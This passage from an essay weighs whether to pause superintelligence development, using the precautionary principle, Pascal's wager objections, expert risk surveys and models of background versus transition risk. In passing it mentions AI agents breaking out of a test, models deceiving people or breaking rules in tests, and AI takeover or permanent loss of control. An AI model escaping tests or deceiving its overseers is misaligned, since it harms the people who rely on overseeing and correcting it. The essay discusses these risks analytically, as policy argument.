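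People can also use the time to learn how to make AI safe, not just whether it is safe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that works on safety first and then repeats the development it would otherwise have done. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. In one version of the plan, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

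The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. The 8% holds only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive it is. In other models, the answer is an assumption. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two countries racing to build general AI, assumes that more time always makes the result safer, though by less and less.

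### The precautionary principle

All these models need probabilities, even if only rough ones. Supporters of the precautionary principle think people can have good reason to act without them. Governments adopted a well-known version of the principle in the Rio Declaration, at the United Nations' 1992 environmental summit. Under this version, where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

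*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies nearly the same wording to artificial general intelligence and concludes that building it clearly meets the test. The paper presents this as the strongest form of the principle, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein classes the Rio wording among the weakest. Sunstein is right, because the wording only rules out one excuse for doing nothing. A government could accept it and still choose better testing over a pause. A prohibition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence needs a stronger principle that puts the burden of proof on the builders.

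The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered one in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It uses the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for everyday life this would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

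1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little for what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious choice secures.
3. The other choices have outcomes they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. If success is worth 100, catastrophe −300 and never building 0, building is better than never building only if the probability of catastrophe is below 25%. Published estimates fall on both sides of 25%, so expected-value calculations give conflicting answers. Extinction is also an outcome almost nobody could accept. A comfortable life under permanent AI control is harder to classify, because some people might accept it.

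Gardiner requires a threat to be realistic, so the rule does not apply to every imaginable disaster. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this requirement. AI could count as a realistic threat because agents have already broken out of a test, and several leading researchers expect worse from more capable systems. But nobody has seen an AI system try to take over the world, and critics who compare the argument to Pascal's wager think the threat is still speculation.

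The condition of Gardiner's rule that is hardest to meet in the case of AI is that people care little for gains above the secured minimum. If nobody builds superintelligence, the minimum is roughly today's world with ordinary progress. A healthy person in a rich country might find that good enough, but someone with a fatal disease would not, nor would many people in poor countries who could gain from the growth Amodei hopes for. Yudkowsky and Soares would not either, since they want superintelligence to exist one day. People who hold that view cannot use Gardiner's rule to defend a permanent ban.

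Advocates of waiting have a stronger case when they defend a pause, because a pause delays AI's benefits by several years rather than giving them up. More people could say they care little about that delay, though a dying patient still could not. Whether a pause meets the condition that people care little about what they give up therefore depends on how long it lasts and whose gains count.

Defending a pause with maximin raises a different problem, however. If people build superintelligence after the pause and it goes wrong, everyone dies, which is also the worst outcome of building it now. Maximin therefore gives no reason to wait, even if ten years of work has cut the risk from 40% to 1%. It favors a pause only if the pause lasts until a catastrophe is no longer a realistic possibility. So maximin supports a ban, or a pause that could last for a very long time, while the condition about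 gains fits a short pause. An advocate of waiting who relies on Gardiner needs a pause long enough to remove the threat but short enough that people don't mind it.

Some philosophers doubt that caution can be reduced to one rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's judgements about precaution better than his principle does. For example, a captain in fog slows down and posts a lookout without first working out the worst possible outcome. Amodei's outside evaluators and shared limits on speed are closer to this kind of caution than to maximin.

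### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible but objects that strong versions forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. A government that refuses nuclear power because a reactor might fail may burn more coal, which also kills people, so a strong version would forbid that too. It would also forbid a pause in AI development, since a pause might delay a defence against a pandemic or let an authoritarian state build superintelligence first.

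Defenders reply that a careful version of the principle does not rule out all options equally. The philosopher Daniel Steel asks people to apply the same standard to the precaution as to the threat. If they call for a pause because of credible evidence that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, they must ask whether there is equally credible evidence that a pause could cause one. A pandemic that ended civilisation would count under that standard, but the deaths of patients during a pause, terrible as they are, would not, because humanity would survive them.

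Steel's test keeps the principle from forbidding every option, but only where the dangers are unequal. Someone who thinks that a pause also brings a serious risk of extinction cannot use the test to decide and has to compare the two risks. A critic can also ask why only existential harms should count. The principle does not settle which standard to use, and a standard of "millions of preventable deaths" would count against the pause.

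Sunstein's other objection concerns the word "irreversible". As he points out in *Irreversibility* (2010), any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A patient who dies in 2031 because a pause delayed a cure cannot be brought back. If irreversible losses call for special caution, critics of a pause can demand the same caution about deaths like this one.

Sunstein suggests two ways to make the word "irreversible" useful. It can mark losses that are different in kind from others and that nothing could replace. Human extinction surely qualifies, but the patient's family could fairly say the same of the patient's death, so this meaning does not clearly favour either side. Or the word can refer to option value, so that a choice is irreversible to the extent that it takes away later choices. In this sense the two losses differ, because the survivors can still change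 their policy after the patient's death but could not after an existential catastrophe. The patient's death is still a loss from waiting, and in the worked example it counts towards the 30 that people should be willing to give up.

Sunstein himself accepts a principle of this kind, which he describes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) as paying a premium to keep things as they are and stay flexible while new information comes in. But a premium can be too high even when the danger is real. If AI has a 50% chance of being safe and a catastrophe is three times as bad as success is good, a pause that costs 10 is worthwhile and a pause that costs 40 is a mistake, although both protect people from the same irreversible loss.

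## The objection that this is Pascal's wager

How much people should give up for the sake of caution depends on how likely the disaster is and how bad it would be. Critics who invoke Pascal's wager worry that advocates of waiting make the disaster sound so bad that its probability stops mattering.

### The wager and the mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal thought that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet on it. A believer gains an eternity of happiness if God exists and loses only some worldly pleasures if he doesn't. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so Pascal concluded that people should try to believe even if they think God probably doesn't exist.

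One well-known reply to Pascal's wager is that there might instead be a god who rewards Muslims or Buddhists rather than Christians. The online essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a god who hides on purpose and punishes anyone who believes anyway. If each of these gods offers an infinite reward or punishment, the wager gives no reason to pick one over another.

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a similar problem that does not depend on infinite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim doubts the story, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging and presented it as a puzzle, not as a reason to pay. In Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger has forgotten his weapon and offers Pascal a huge reward for his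 wallet. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. A promise of a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life is then worth 1,000 happy days on average, which is more than the wallet is worth. Hardly anyone thinks Pascal should hand over the wallet, but philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

The philosopher Neil Manson brought Pascal's wager into the debate about precaution in 2002. Some advocates of precaution argue, roughly, that we should stop any activity that might cause a catastrophe worse than anything we could lose by stopping it, however unlikely the catastrophe is. Manson pointed out that this argument has the same form as the wager and the same weakness. Burning oil might ruin the climate, but giving it up might wreck the economy and lead, through political chaos, to nuclear war. If a mere possibility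 of catastrophe is enough, the same argument supports both giving up oil and continuing to burn it.

People who call the argument for waiting a Pascal's wager may have any of four complaints in mind:

- The probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny.
- Nobody knows the probability, so the numbers are invented.
- The chance that a particular action would prevent the catastrophe is tiny.
- Waiting could just as conceivably cause a catastrophe.

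An answer to one of these may not answer another. For example, someone can put the risk at 50% and still think nothing we do now would change it.

### Is the probability tiny?

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post by someone who works on existential risk, suggests that probabilities of one in a million or more are not Pascalian, because people routinely take precautions against risks that small. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes as a result. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each flight. By this standard, a 1% risk is far too large to be Pascalian. The essay on Pascal's wager makes the same point by noting that about 1% of people have red hair. Its author guesses, when pressed, that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is "maybe 1%".

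AI researchers usually give higher probabilities, though for a less specific question. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The response rate was 15%. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who saw that wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with answers ranging from 0% to 100%. The other respondents saw slightly different versions. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10%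 chance.

AI Impacts published the next edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

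Few of the invited researchers replied, and those who were worried might have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some reasons to doubt that this changed the result much. The 2023 invitation described the survey's topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed activists are unlikely to have produced the figure. But many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question, so their 5% is weak evidence about the danger itself.

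A more serious doubt is whether people who write "5%" mean anything like 5%. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues told one group of respondents the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way. A drop that large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million, well below the threshold of one in a million.

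AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. People who have thought a lot about the subject also give estimates similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's, and these would probably be lower if careful thought exposed a mistake. The defence is reasonable, but AI Impacts could test it directly by asking AI researchers the question in the "1 in X" form.

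In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of AI experts to estimate the chance of a different outcome, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median estimate of 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. These figures are not estimates of existential catastrophe, because humanity could survive and recover from such a disaster. They also leave out a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The panel's lowest median was 0.08%, for a disaster by 2030 in the slow case, which is still 800 times one in a million.

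Well-known individual estimates are higher still, but they differ in time frame and conditions, so averaging them would make no sense. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for the next decade is his personal view, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he considers the risk from today's models low. Irving gave a figure of 50% without a date. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

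Some critics have specific reasons for expecting a much lower risk. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks an AI system that tried to make a doomsday virus would probably fail. He told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that the work involves many steps and that everything collapses if one is out of place. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), other optimists expect AI to need people to build and control things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop. These are good reasons to lower an estimate. But an attempt that would probably fail could still have much more than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and an AI system that failed might try again. Critics who think the risk is tiny still have to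 show that it is, and comparing the case to Pascal's wager does not do that.

### Are the numbers invented?

Many people who bring up Pascal object that the estimated risk of extinction from superintelligence can't be checked against a track record. Airlines know how often engines fail because they have counted failures over millions of flights, but no such count exists for superintelligence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof if they are to differ from religious ones. People who raise this objection don't want governments to base laws on an untested belief, whether the believer puts the probability at 1% or 50%, so replying that 10% is not a tiny number doesn't answer them.

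The estimates have some basis, since alignment is unsolved, current models sometimes deceive people or break rules in tests, and companies are trying to make them more capable. But turning these facts into a percentage takes judgement, and the surveys show that this judgement is unreliable. In 2023 the median estimate was 5% for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way, but 10% for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control it, even though the first category includes the second and so cannot be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, and a group with settled opinions would not have answered like this.

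Wording affects other answers even more. In the survey published in 2026, the median researcher gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and says these surveys may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve.

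*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey's question and got a median answer of 10%. The models' agreement with the researchers is not independent evidence, because they learned from text that people wrote, including a great deal about AI risk.

AI Impacts treats the survey answers as rough estimates and does not want anyone to act on the exact figures. But it points out that every policy depends on a guess about the future. A government that lets companies keep developing AI is guessing that the risk is small enough to accept. This doesn't show which guess is better, but it does mean that a government still relies on a guess even if it refuses to put a number on the risk.

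People can often decide without an exact figure. The table applies the rule for comparing building now with building later, on the assumptions that a catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good and that waiting removes a fifth of the risk.

| Risk if built now | Risk after waiting | Largest share of the benefits worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
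| 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |

If the delay would use up 1% of the benefits, waiting is worthwhile whenever the starting risk is above 2.5%. Someone who is sure the risk is between 5% and 50% can therefore support the delay without a more precise estimate. A range of 0.1% to 50% is too wide to decide the question, because it includes risks below 2.5%.

Suppose that person thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that Irving is right and it is 50%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%, which is not negligible and is enough to justify the delay. It would fall below 2.5% only if the person thought Irving had less than about a one in twenty chance of being right.

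This calculation is open to abuse, because anyone, including Pascal's mugger, can claim that something has a 50% chance of killing everybody. A high estimate deserves weight only if there are reasons behind it. According to the essay on Pascal's wager, one such reason is that many people who work on AI think it might kill everyone on Earth, while engineers who work on malaria vaccines or new batteries don't think that about their inventions.

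There are also reasons to trust these people less. The same essay notes that someone who becomes convinced that AI will soon cause extinction may take a job trying to prevent it, while someone who looks at the evidence and is not convinced does something else. This makes the people who study the danger for a living more alarmed than the average person who has considered it. An audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50% before the event began. Cynics add that AI companies may exaggerate the danger to attract regulation that keeps out new competitors.

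A sceptic can allow for all this by cutting the experts' estimates, perhaps by a factor of ten. A 10% estimate would then become 1%, and waiting would be worthwhile only if it sacrificed less than 0.4% of the benefits. This is a good argument against a pause that is long or sacrifices much of the benefits, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with Pascal's wager.

### Is the chance of making a difference tiny?

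Whether an argument for acting against a risk is Pascalian depends on how much the action lowers the risk, so an argument can be Pascalian even when the risk is very high. Suppose a town has a 50% chance of flooding tomorrow, and a stranger offers to stop the rain by dancing for $100. The flood is likely, but the dance almost certainly won't prevent it, so paying the stranger is no wiser than handing a wallet to Pascal's mugger.

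The rule for waiting already accounts for this because it uses the difference between the two risks. If a pause cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 8%, it would save an average of 160 million of the eight billion people alive today. If it cut the risk by only one in a trillion, it would save less than a hundredth of one life on average. An advocate could still defend the pause by counting the 10<sup>23</sup> future people in Bostrom's estimate, which brings the average to 100 billion lives. That would be a Pascalian argument even if the starting risk were 50%, because it multiplies a tiny effect by an enormous number. Advocates of a pause therefore need reasons to think a pause would work, as well as evidence that AI is dangerous.

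Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a deadly AI catastrophe this century eight percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, which hints at the size of the effect. Many wrote that speed leaves governments and society less time to adapt. A pause might not reduce the risk by as much, because slow progress without a pause would probably mean that powerful AI is hard to build, and a pause would not make it harder. Still, the experts' estimates are far larger than one in a trillion.

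Individuals face a different problem, because one campaigner is very unlikely to be the reason a government adopts a pause. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* compares this with work that people admire. One pilot's preparation rarely prevents a crash, and astronomers watch for giant asteroids even though the chance of a hit this century is between one in a million and one in ten million. A voter in a large election also has only a tiny chance of deciding the result. Many small efforts can add up to a large one, but nobody would contribute if everyone dismissed their own part as too small to matter.

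Suppose a million campaigners together make a pause one percentage point more likely, and a pause would cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points. On average, they save 1.6 million people alive today, or 1.6 each. But if the pause would also delay treatments and cause other deaths, each campaigner is responsible for a millionth of those deaths too. Dividing both the benefits and the harms by a million doesn't change whether the policy is good. It only affects whether campaigning is a sensible use of someone's time.

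The comparison with aviation is also less helpful because airlines have decades of records showing which precautions work, and campaigners have nothing similar. A commenter on the post describes having to multiply five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten, to work out whether a year of AI safety research would help, so the answer could be wrong by a factor of 100,000. The research might even do harm if, for instance, it produced a technique that made AI more capable.

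### Could waiting cause a catastrophe?

Manson's objection also applies to AI. Someone could imagine that a pause would provoke an alien invasion, or that a future superintelligence would punish everyone who had delayed it. If possibility were all that mattered, these fears would count against a pause just as the fear of losing control counts in its favour.

Another commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests checking whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. The argument of Pascal's mugger fails this test. For all Pascal knows, a hidden "anti-mugger" will give an even larger reward to people who keep their wallets, and he has no reason to think either is more likely.

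The evidence about AI is not balanced in this way. The unsolved alignment problem and the attack on Hugging Face are evidence of a possible catastrophe, though not proof that one is coming. Nobody has comparable evidence of hostile aliens or vengeful machines. People can ignore those possibilities for the same reason that Pascal can ignore the anti-mugger.

Some dangers of waiting are much more realistic. A pause might leave the world without AI that could have stopped a pandemic, and pandemics have killed millions of people. These dangers do not cancel out the danger from AI just because both are conceivable, so people have to compare how likely they are. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about catastrophes from every cause. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 15% and attributes about two thirds of the risk to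 AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. So these experts think rapid progress would make AI more dangerous than everything else combined, although the shares do not show how far AI might reduce the other dangers. AI could still prevent more catastrophes than it causes, but that is a question of evidence that Manson's objection does not help to settle.

### When the loss outranks everything else

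The comparison with Pascal's wager is fair if advocates of waiting treat extinction as infinitely bad. Any reduction in the risk is then worth any sacrifice, so people should accept a thousand-year delay to lower the risk by one in a trillion, and give up malaria vaccines if there is any chance that vaccines could lead to extinction. Advocates also couldn't choose between a one-day pause and a ten-year pause if both lowered the risk slightly, because both would have infinite value. And if a pause carried its own small risk of extinction, they would have to subtract one infinite loss from another, which has no definite answer.

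Few people call extinction infinitely bad, but some say that no benefit could justify any risk of it, which has much the same consequences. On this view, people should always choose the option with the lowest risk of extinction and consider the benefits only to break a tie. Kim comes close to this view when he says that no rational person would press any of his ten buttons. One could test whether he holds it by asking what he would do if there were a trillion buttons and all but one would cure every disease. Someone who still refused to press one would hold the view. A person who would press one of the trillion but none of the ten thinks extinction is extremely bad but still weighs it against the benefits.

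The rule for waiting works with finite stakes and a risk of several percent, so advocates who use it need neither infinite losses nor tiny probabilities. With finite stakes, however, a pause can turn out not to be worth it, even for people who take the danger seriously. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace and another 34% a faster one. Since 51% put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10% or more, at least roughly one researcher in six seems to accept a risk that high without wanting AI to slow down.

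## The objection that AI would reduce other dangers

Someone can believe that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and still want it soon, because the world without it is dangerous too. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, lists nuclear weapons, engineered biology and climate change alongside AI among the new human-made threats. An aligned superintelligence might detect a new virus within days and design a vaccine, help governments keep nuclear weapons under control, and foresee the dangers of future technologies. During a pause, humanity would have to survive these threats without that help. If an engineered pandemic killed everyone in the eighth year of a ten-year pause, the pause might have led to the kind of catastrophe its supporters wanted to prevent.

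People who raise this objection agree with those who want to wait that extinction is the main outcome to avoid, so they don't need to mention cures or economic growth. They can also meet Steel's demand that a precaution face the same standard as the threat, because the danger they see in a pause is itself existential. *Differential technological development*, an early essay on the question, used a survey from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. On a simple reading of the answers, speeding up advanced AI could easily have reduced humanity's total exposure to the most extreme dangers.

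### Background risk and transition risk

Suppose a ship is anchored in an exposed bay, with a safe harbour beyond a line of rocks. Each night at anchor adds to the total risk of being caught in a storm. The crew has to pass the rocks only once, and the passage may be safer in daylight. Whether they should wait depends on how likely a storm is and how much safer daylight would make the passage.

A background risk builds up over time, while a transition risk comes from making a particular change. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he calls them state risks and step risks. Asteroids are a background risk, since one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A background risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. Building superintelligence is mainly a transition risk. Delay does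 not automatically increase that risk, and may reduce it if people use the time well.

Some dangers are hard to classify. Inventing a new way to engineer viruses is a transition, but if thousands of people can then use it, the chance that one of them starts a pandemic builds up every year.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of these threats would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese used most of Ord's estimates to ask whether a delay would make humanity safer.

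| Source of danger | Ord's estimate for 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers that people create | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers that people create | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
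| Everything together | 1 in 6 |

If the dangers other than AI are independent, their combined risk is about 8.7% over the century, or roughly 0.09% a year. Ord thinks any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* doubts that anyone can be even that precise. It also points out that Ord never says what "unaligned AI" covers. If his one in ten includes deliberate misuse of AI, alignment would not remove all of that risk, because an aligned system might obey a murderous owner.

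More than half of the 8.7% comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" dangers. The "other" dangers include nanotechnology, permanent dictatorships, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments. These figures are the hardest to check, and it is hard to know whether AI would protect people from such dangers or bring them about sooner. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the figures for engineered pandemics and AI are too high. Lower figures would weaken both the case for hurrying, which rests partly on the pandemic risk, and the case for waiting, which rests on the AI risk.

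Ord reviewed the four best-known risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5°C and 4°C. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen, with a war in Ukraine and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia due to expire in 2026. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers, and The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a later podcast page, still reports his estimate of the total risk as roughly one in six.

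In July 2026, Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he favours a moratorium on superintelligence because humanity has not shown that it can build it safely or that anyone has the right to.

### Passing through a dangerous period faster

Faster technological progress might make humanity safer even if the new technologies are dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. In this model, moving through a dangerous stage faster lowers the total risk because the world spends less time in it. If the stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe is 9.5%. At double speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 4.9%.

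Faster technological development helps only if it leads to a safer stage. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed. Stopping development would not prevent this, since a world stuck at today's level of technology would face today's risk every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repeats one would end in catastrophe.

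They expect a safer stage because richer societies can afford to spend more on safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of spending matters less to them and a long future matters more, so they are willing to give up more to protect it. Under sensible policy, the yearly risk can rise for a while and then fall. In one of their examples, leaping ten years ahead at a time when the risk is 0.1% a year raises the world's chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%, a small but real gain. If the leap also left less time for alignment and added two percentage points to the danger from AI, humanity would be worse off.

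The result is much weaker for transition risk, the danger that comes from introducing new technology, which matters most with superintelligence. If doubling the speed of development doubles the yearly danger, the total danger stays the same, because the period lasts half as long. If it more than doubles the yearly danger, for example because companies skip tests, a catastrophe becomes more likely. Good safety policy can make speed helpful in more cases, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner find no general answer. When transition risk is the only danger, a complete halt is the safest choice.

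They also assume that all technologies speed up together. They give a counterexample themselves, in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable however fast everything else moves, and faster growth turns an avoidable catastrophe into a certain one. Advocates of waiting fear something similar about alignment. Work on vaccines could continue during a pause in general AI. But if AI would have sped up that work, a pause would slow some of the protection along with the danger.

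### How long to wait

In 2021, Damon Binder published a simple model that combines both kinds of risk and gives a best date for building superintelligence. He assumed that an aligned superintelligence would end all other existential risk and a misaligned one would kill everyone. He sought only to maximise the chance of reaching the good outcome, so he did not count deaths from disease and ageing during the wait.

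Let *h* be the background risk per year, *q* the catastrophe probability if people build superintelligence at a given time, and *s* the rate at which *q* falls. One more year of waiting lowers the risk from AI by about *sq*. It also exposes humanity to the background risk *h*, but this changes the result only in the 1 − *q* of cases where AI would have gone well. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as *sq* is greater than *h*(1 − *q*). The best time to build comes when the two are equal, which happens when

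*q* = *h* / (*h* + *s*).

Suppose *q* starts at 10% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, while the background risk stays at 0.1% a year, close to Ord's figure. In the first year, waiting removes about one percentage point of risk from AI and adds 0.09 points of other risk. The yearly gain shrinks as AI becomes safer, and waiting stops being worthwhile when *q* reaches 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. That takes ln(10.1) / 0.1, or about 23 years.

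Building AI at once gives humanity a 90% chance of the good outcome, and waiting 23 years raises that to 96.7%. There is a 2.3% chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait, which is a real danger but a smaller one than the wait removes. The exact length of the wait hardly matters, since any wait between 15 and 35 years comes within half a percentage point of the best result. Even waiting 100 years, at 90.5%, is slightly better than building at once.

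The best wait is shorter when the background risk is higher:

| Background risk per year | Over a century | AI risk at which to build | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 58 years |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1% | 23 years |
| 0.2% | 18% | 2% | 16 years |
| 0.5% | 39% | 4.8% | 7 years |
| 1.11% | 67% | 10% | None |

Building at once would be justified only if the background risk were at least about 1.1% a year, which would give humanity a one in three chance of lasting a century without superintelligence. Ord's estimates imply a background risk about one-twelfth as high. If the risk were 0.3% a year instead of 0.1%, the best wait would still be 12 years, and if it were a third of 0.1%, the best wait would be 34 years. Critics would do better to attack the assumption that AI gets 10% safer each year, because people should build at once if the improvement is below about 0.9% a year.

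Binder's model also counts against a permanent ban. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, something will eventually destroy humanity, so even a very dangerous superintelligence is worth trying at some point. That conclusion depends on people never making the world much safer without one. Ord hopes they can reach "existential security", in which institutions and treaties have brought the risk down and keep it low. He thinks this could take decades, but his account doesn't require a superintelligence.

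A government might build AI sooner than humanity as a whole should. If its leaders see a 1% chance each year that an enemy will destroy their country, then by the same formula they have a reason to build once the risk from AI falls to 9%. Binder concluded that spreading a new safety technique could increase the danger by making AI just safe enough for such a government to build it. But if AI was going to become that safe anyway, the government would soon have built it without the technique, at higher risk. The technique does harm only if the extra time without it would have brought something better, such as a treaty.

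### Which dangerous technology comes first

A single figure for background risk combines old and new dangers, though the old ones contribute far less. By Ord's estimates, the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters is about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times that amount. He thinks that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years for superintelligence without adding much risk.

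Most of the remaining danger comes from technologies that are still developing, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. McAleese puts their combined risk at about 8% this century, nearly as high as Ord's 10% for AI, and considers them the best reason to hurry. An aligned superintelligence could help people handle these technologies if it came first. If it came last, humanity would have to survive all of them without its help and then face the danger from AI.

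If the risk from AI is 10% whenever people build it, building it first gives a 90% chance of surviving both AI and the other technologies. Facing the other technologies first, with their 8% risk, lowers that chance to 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83%. To make up the difference, waiting would have to cut the risk from AI to about 2%. This is a serious argument against a pause that lasts most of the century. A ten-year pause would expose humanity only to the dangers that arrive in those ten years, a risk of about 0.8% if the danger is spread evenly. It may be uneven, since one breakthrough in biology could put much of the century's risk into a few years.

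McAleese doesn't recommend rushing, because that would leave less time for alignment and could cancel the benefit of having AI first. He prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Superintelligence could then arrive later without leaving humanity exposed to the other dangers in the meantime. He admits that this may take more cooperation than countries can manage. Still, governments that could enforce a worldwide pause on AI would also have a better chance than today's governments of restraining the most dangerous biological research.

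### Could narrower tools do the protecting?

Some of the best protection against pandemics doesn't need superintelligence. Ord describes metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. It might reveal a new virus in waste water or airport air before anyone fell ill. Filters and germicidal ultraviolet light could clean the air in offices and schools. These tools work against both natural and engineered germs, and research on them gives little help to an attacker. People also developed several Covid vaccines within a year, faster than any earlier vaccine.

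Ord also thinks that advanced AI systems need not be agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. Governments might outlaw advanced agents and still use other advanced systems, including for safety research. This would allow more than specialised programs such as AlphaFold, and so would provide more of the protection that critics of a pause want. But Ord said this in 2024 about language models that were not agents by nature, and companies have since worked hard to turn them into agents.

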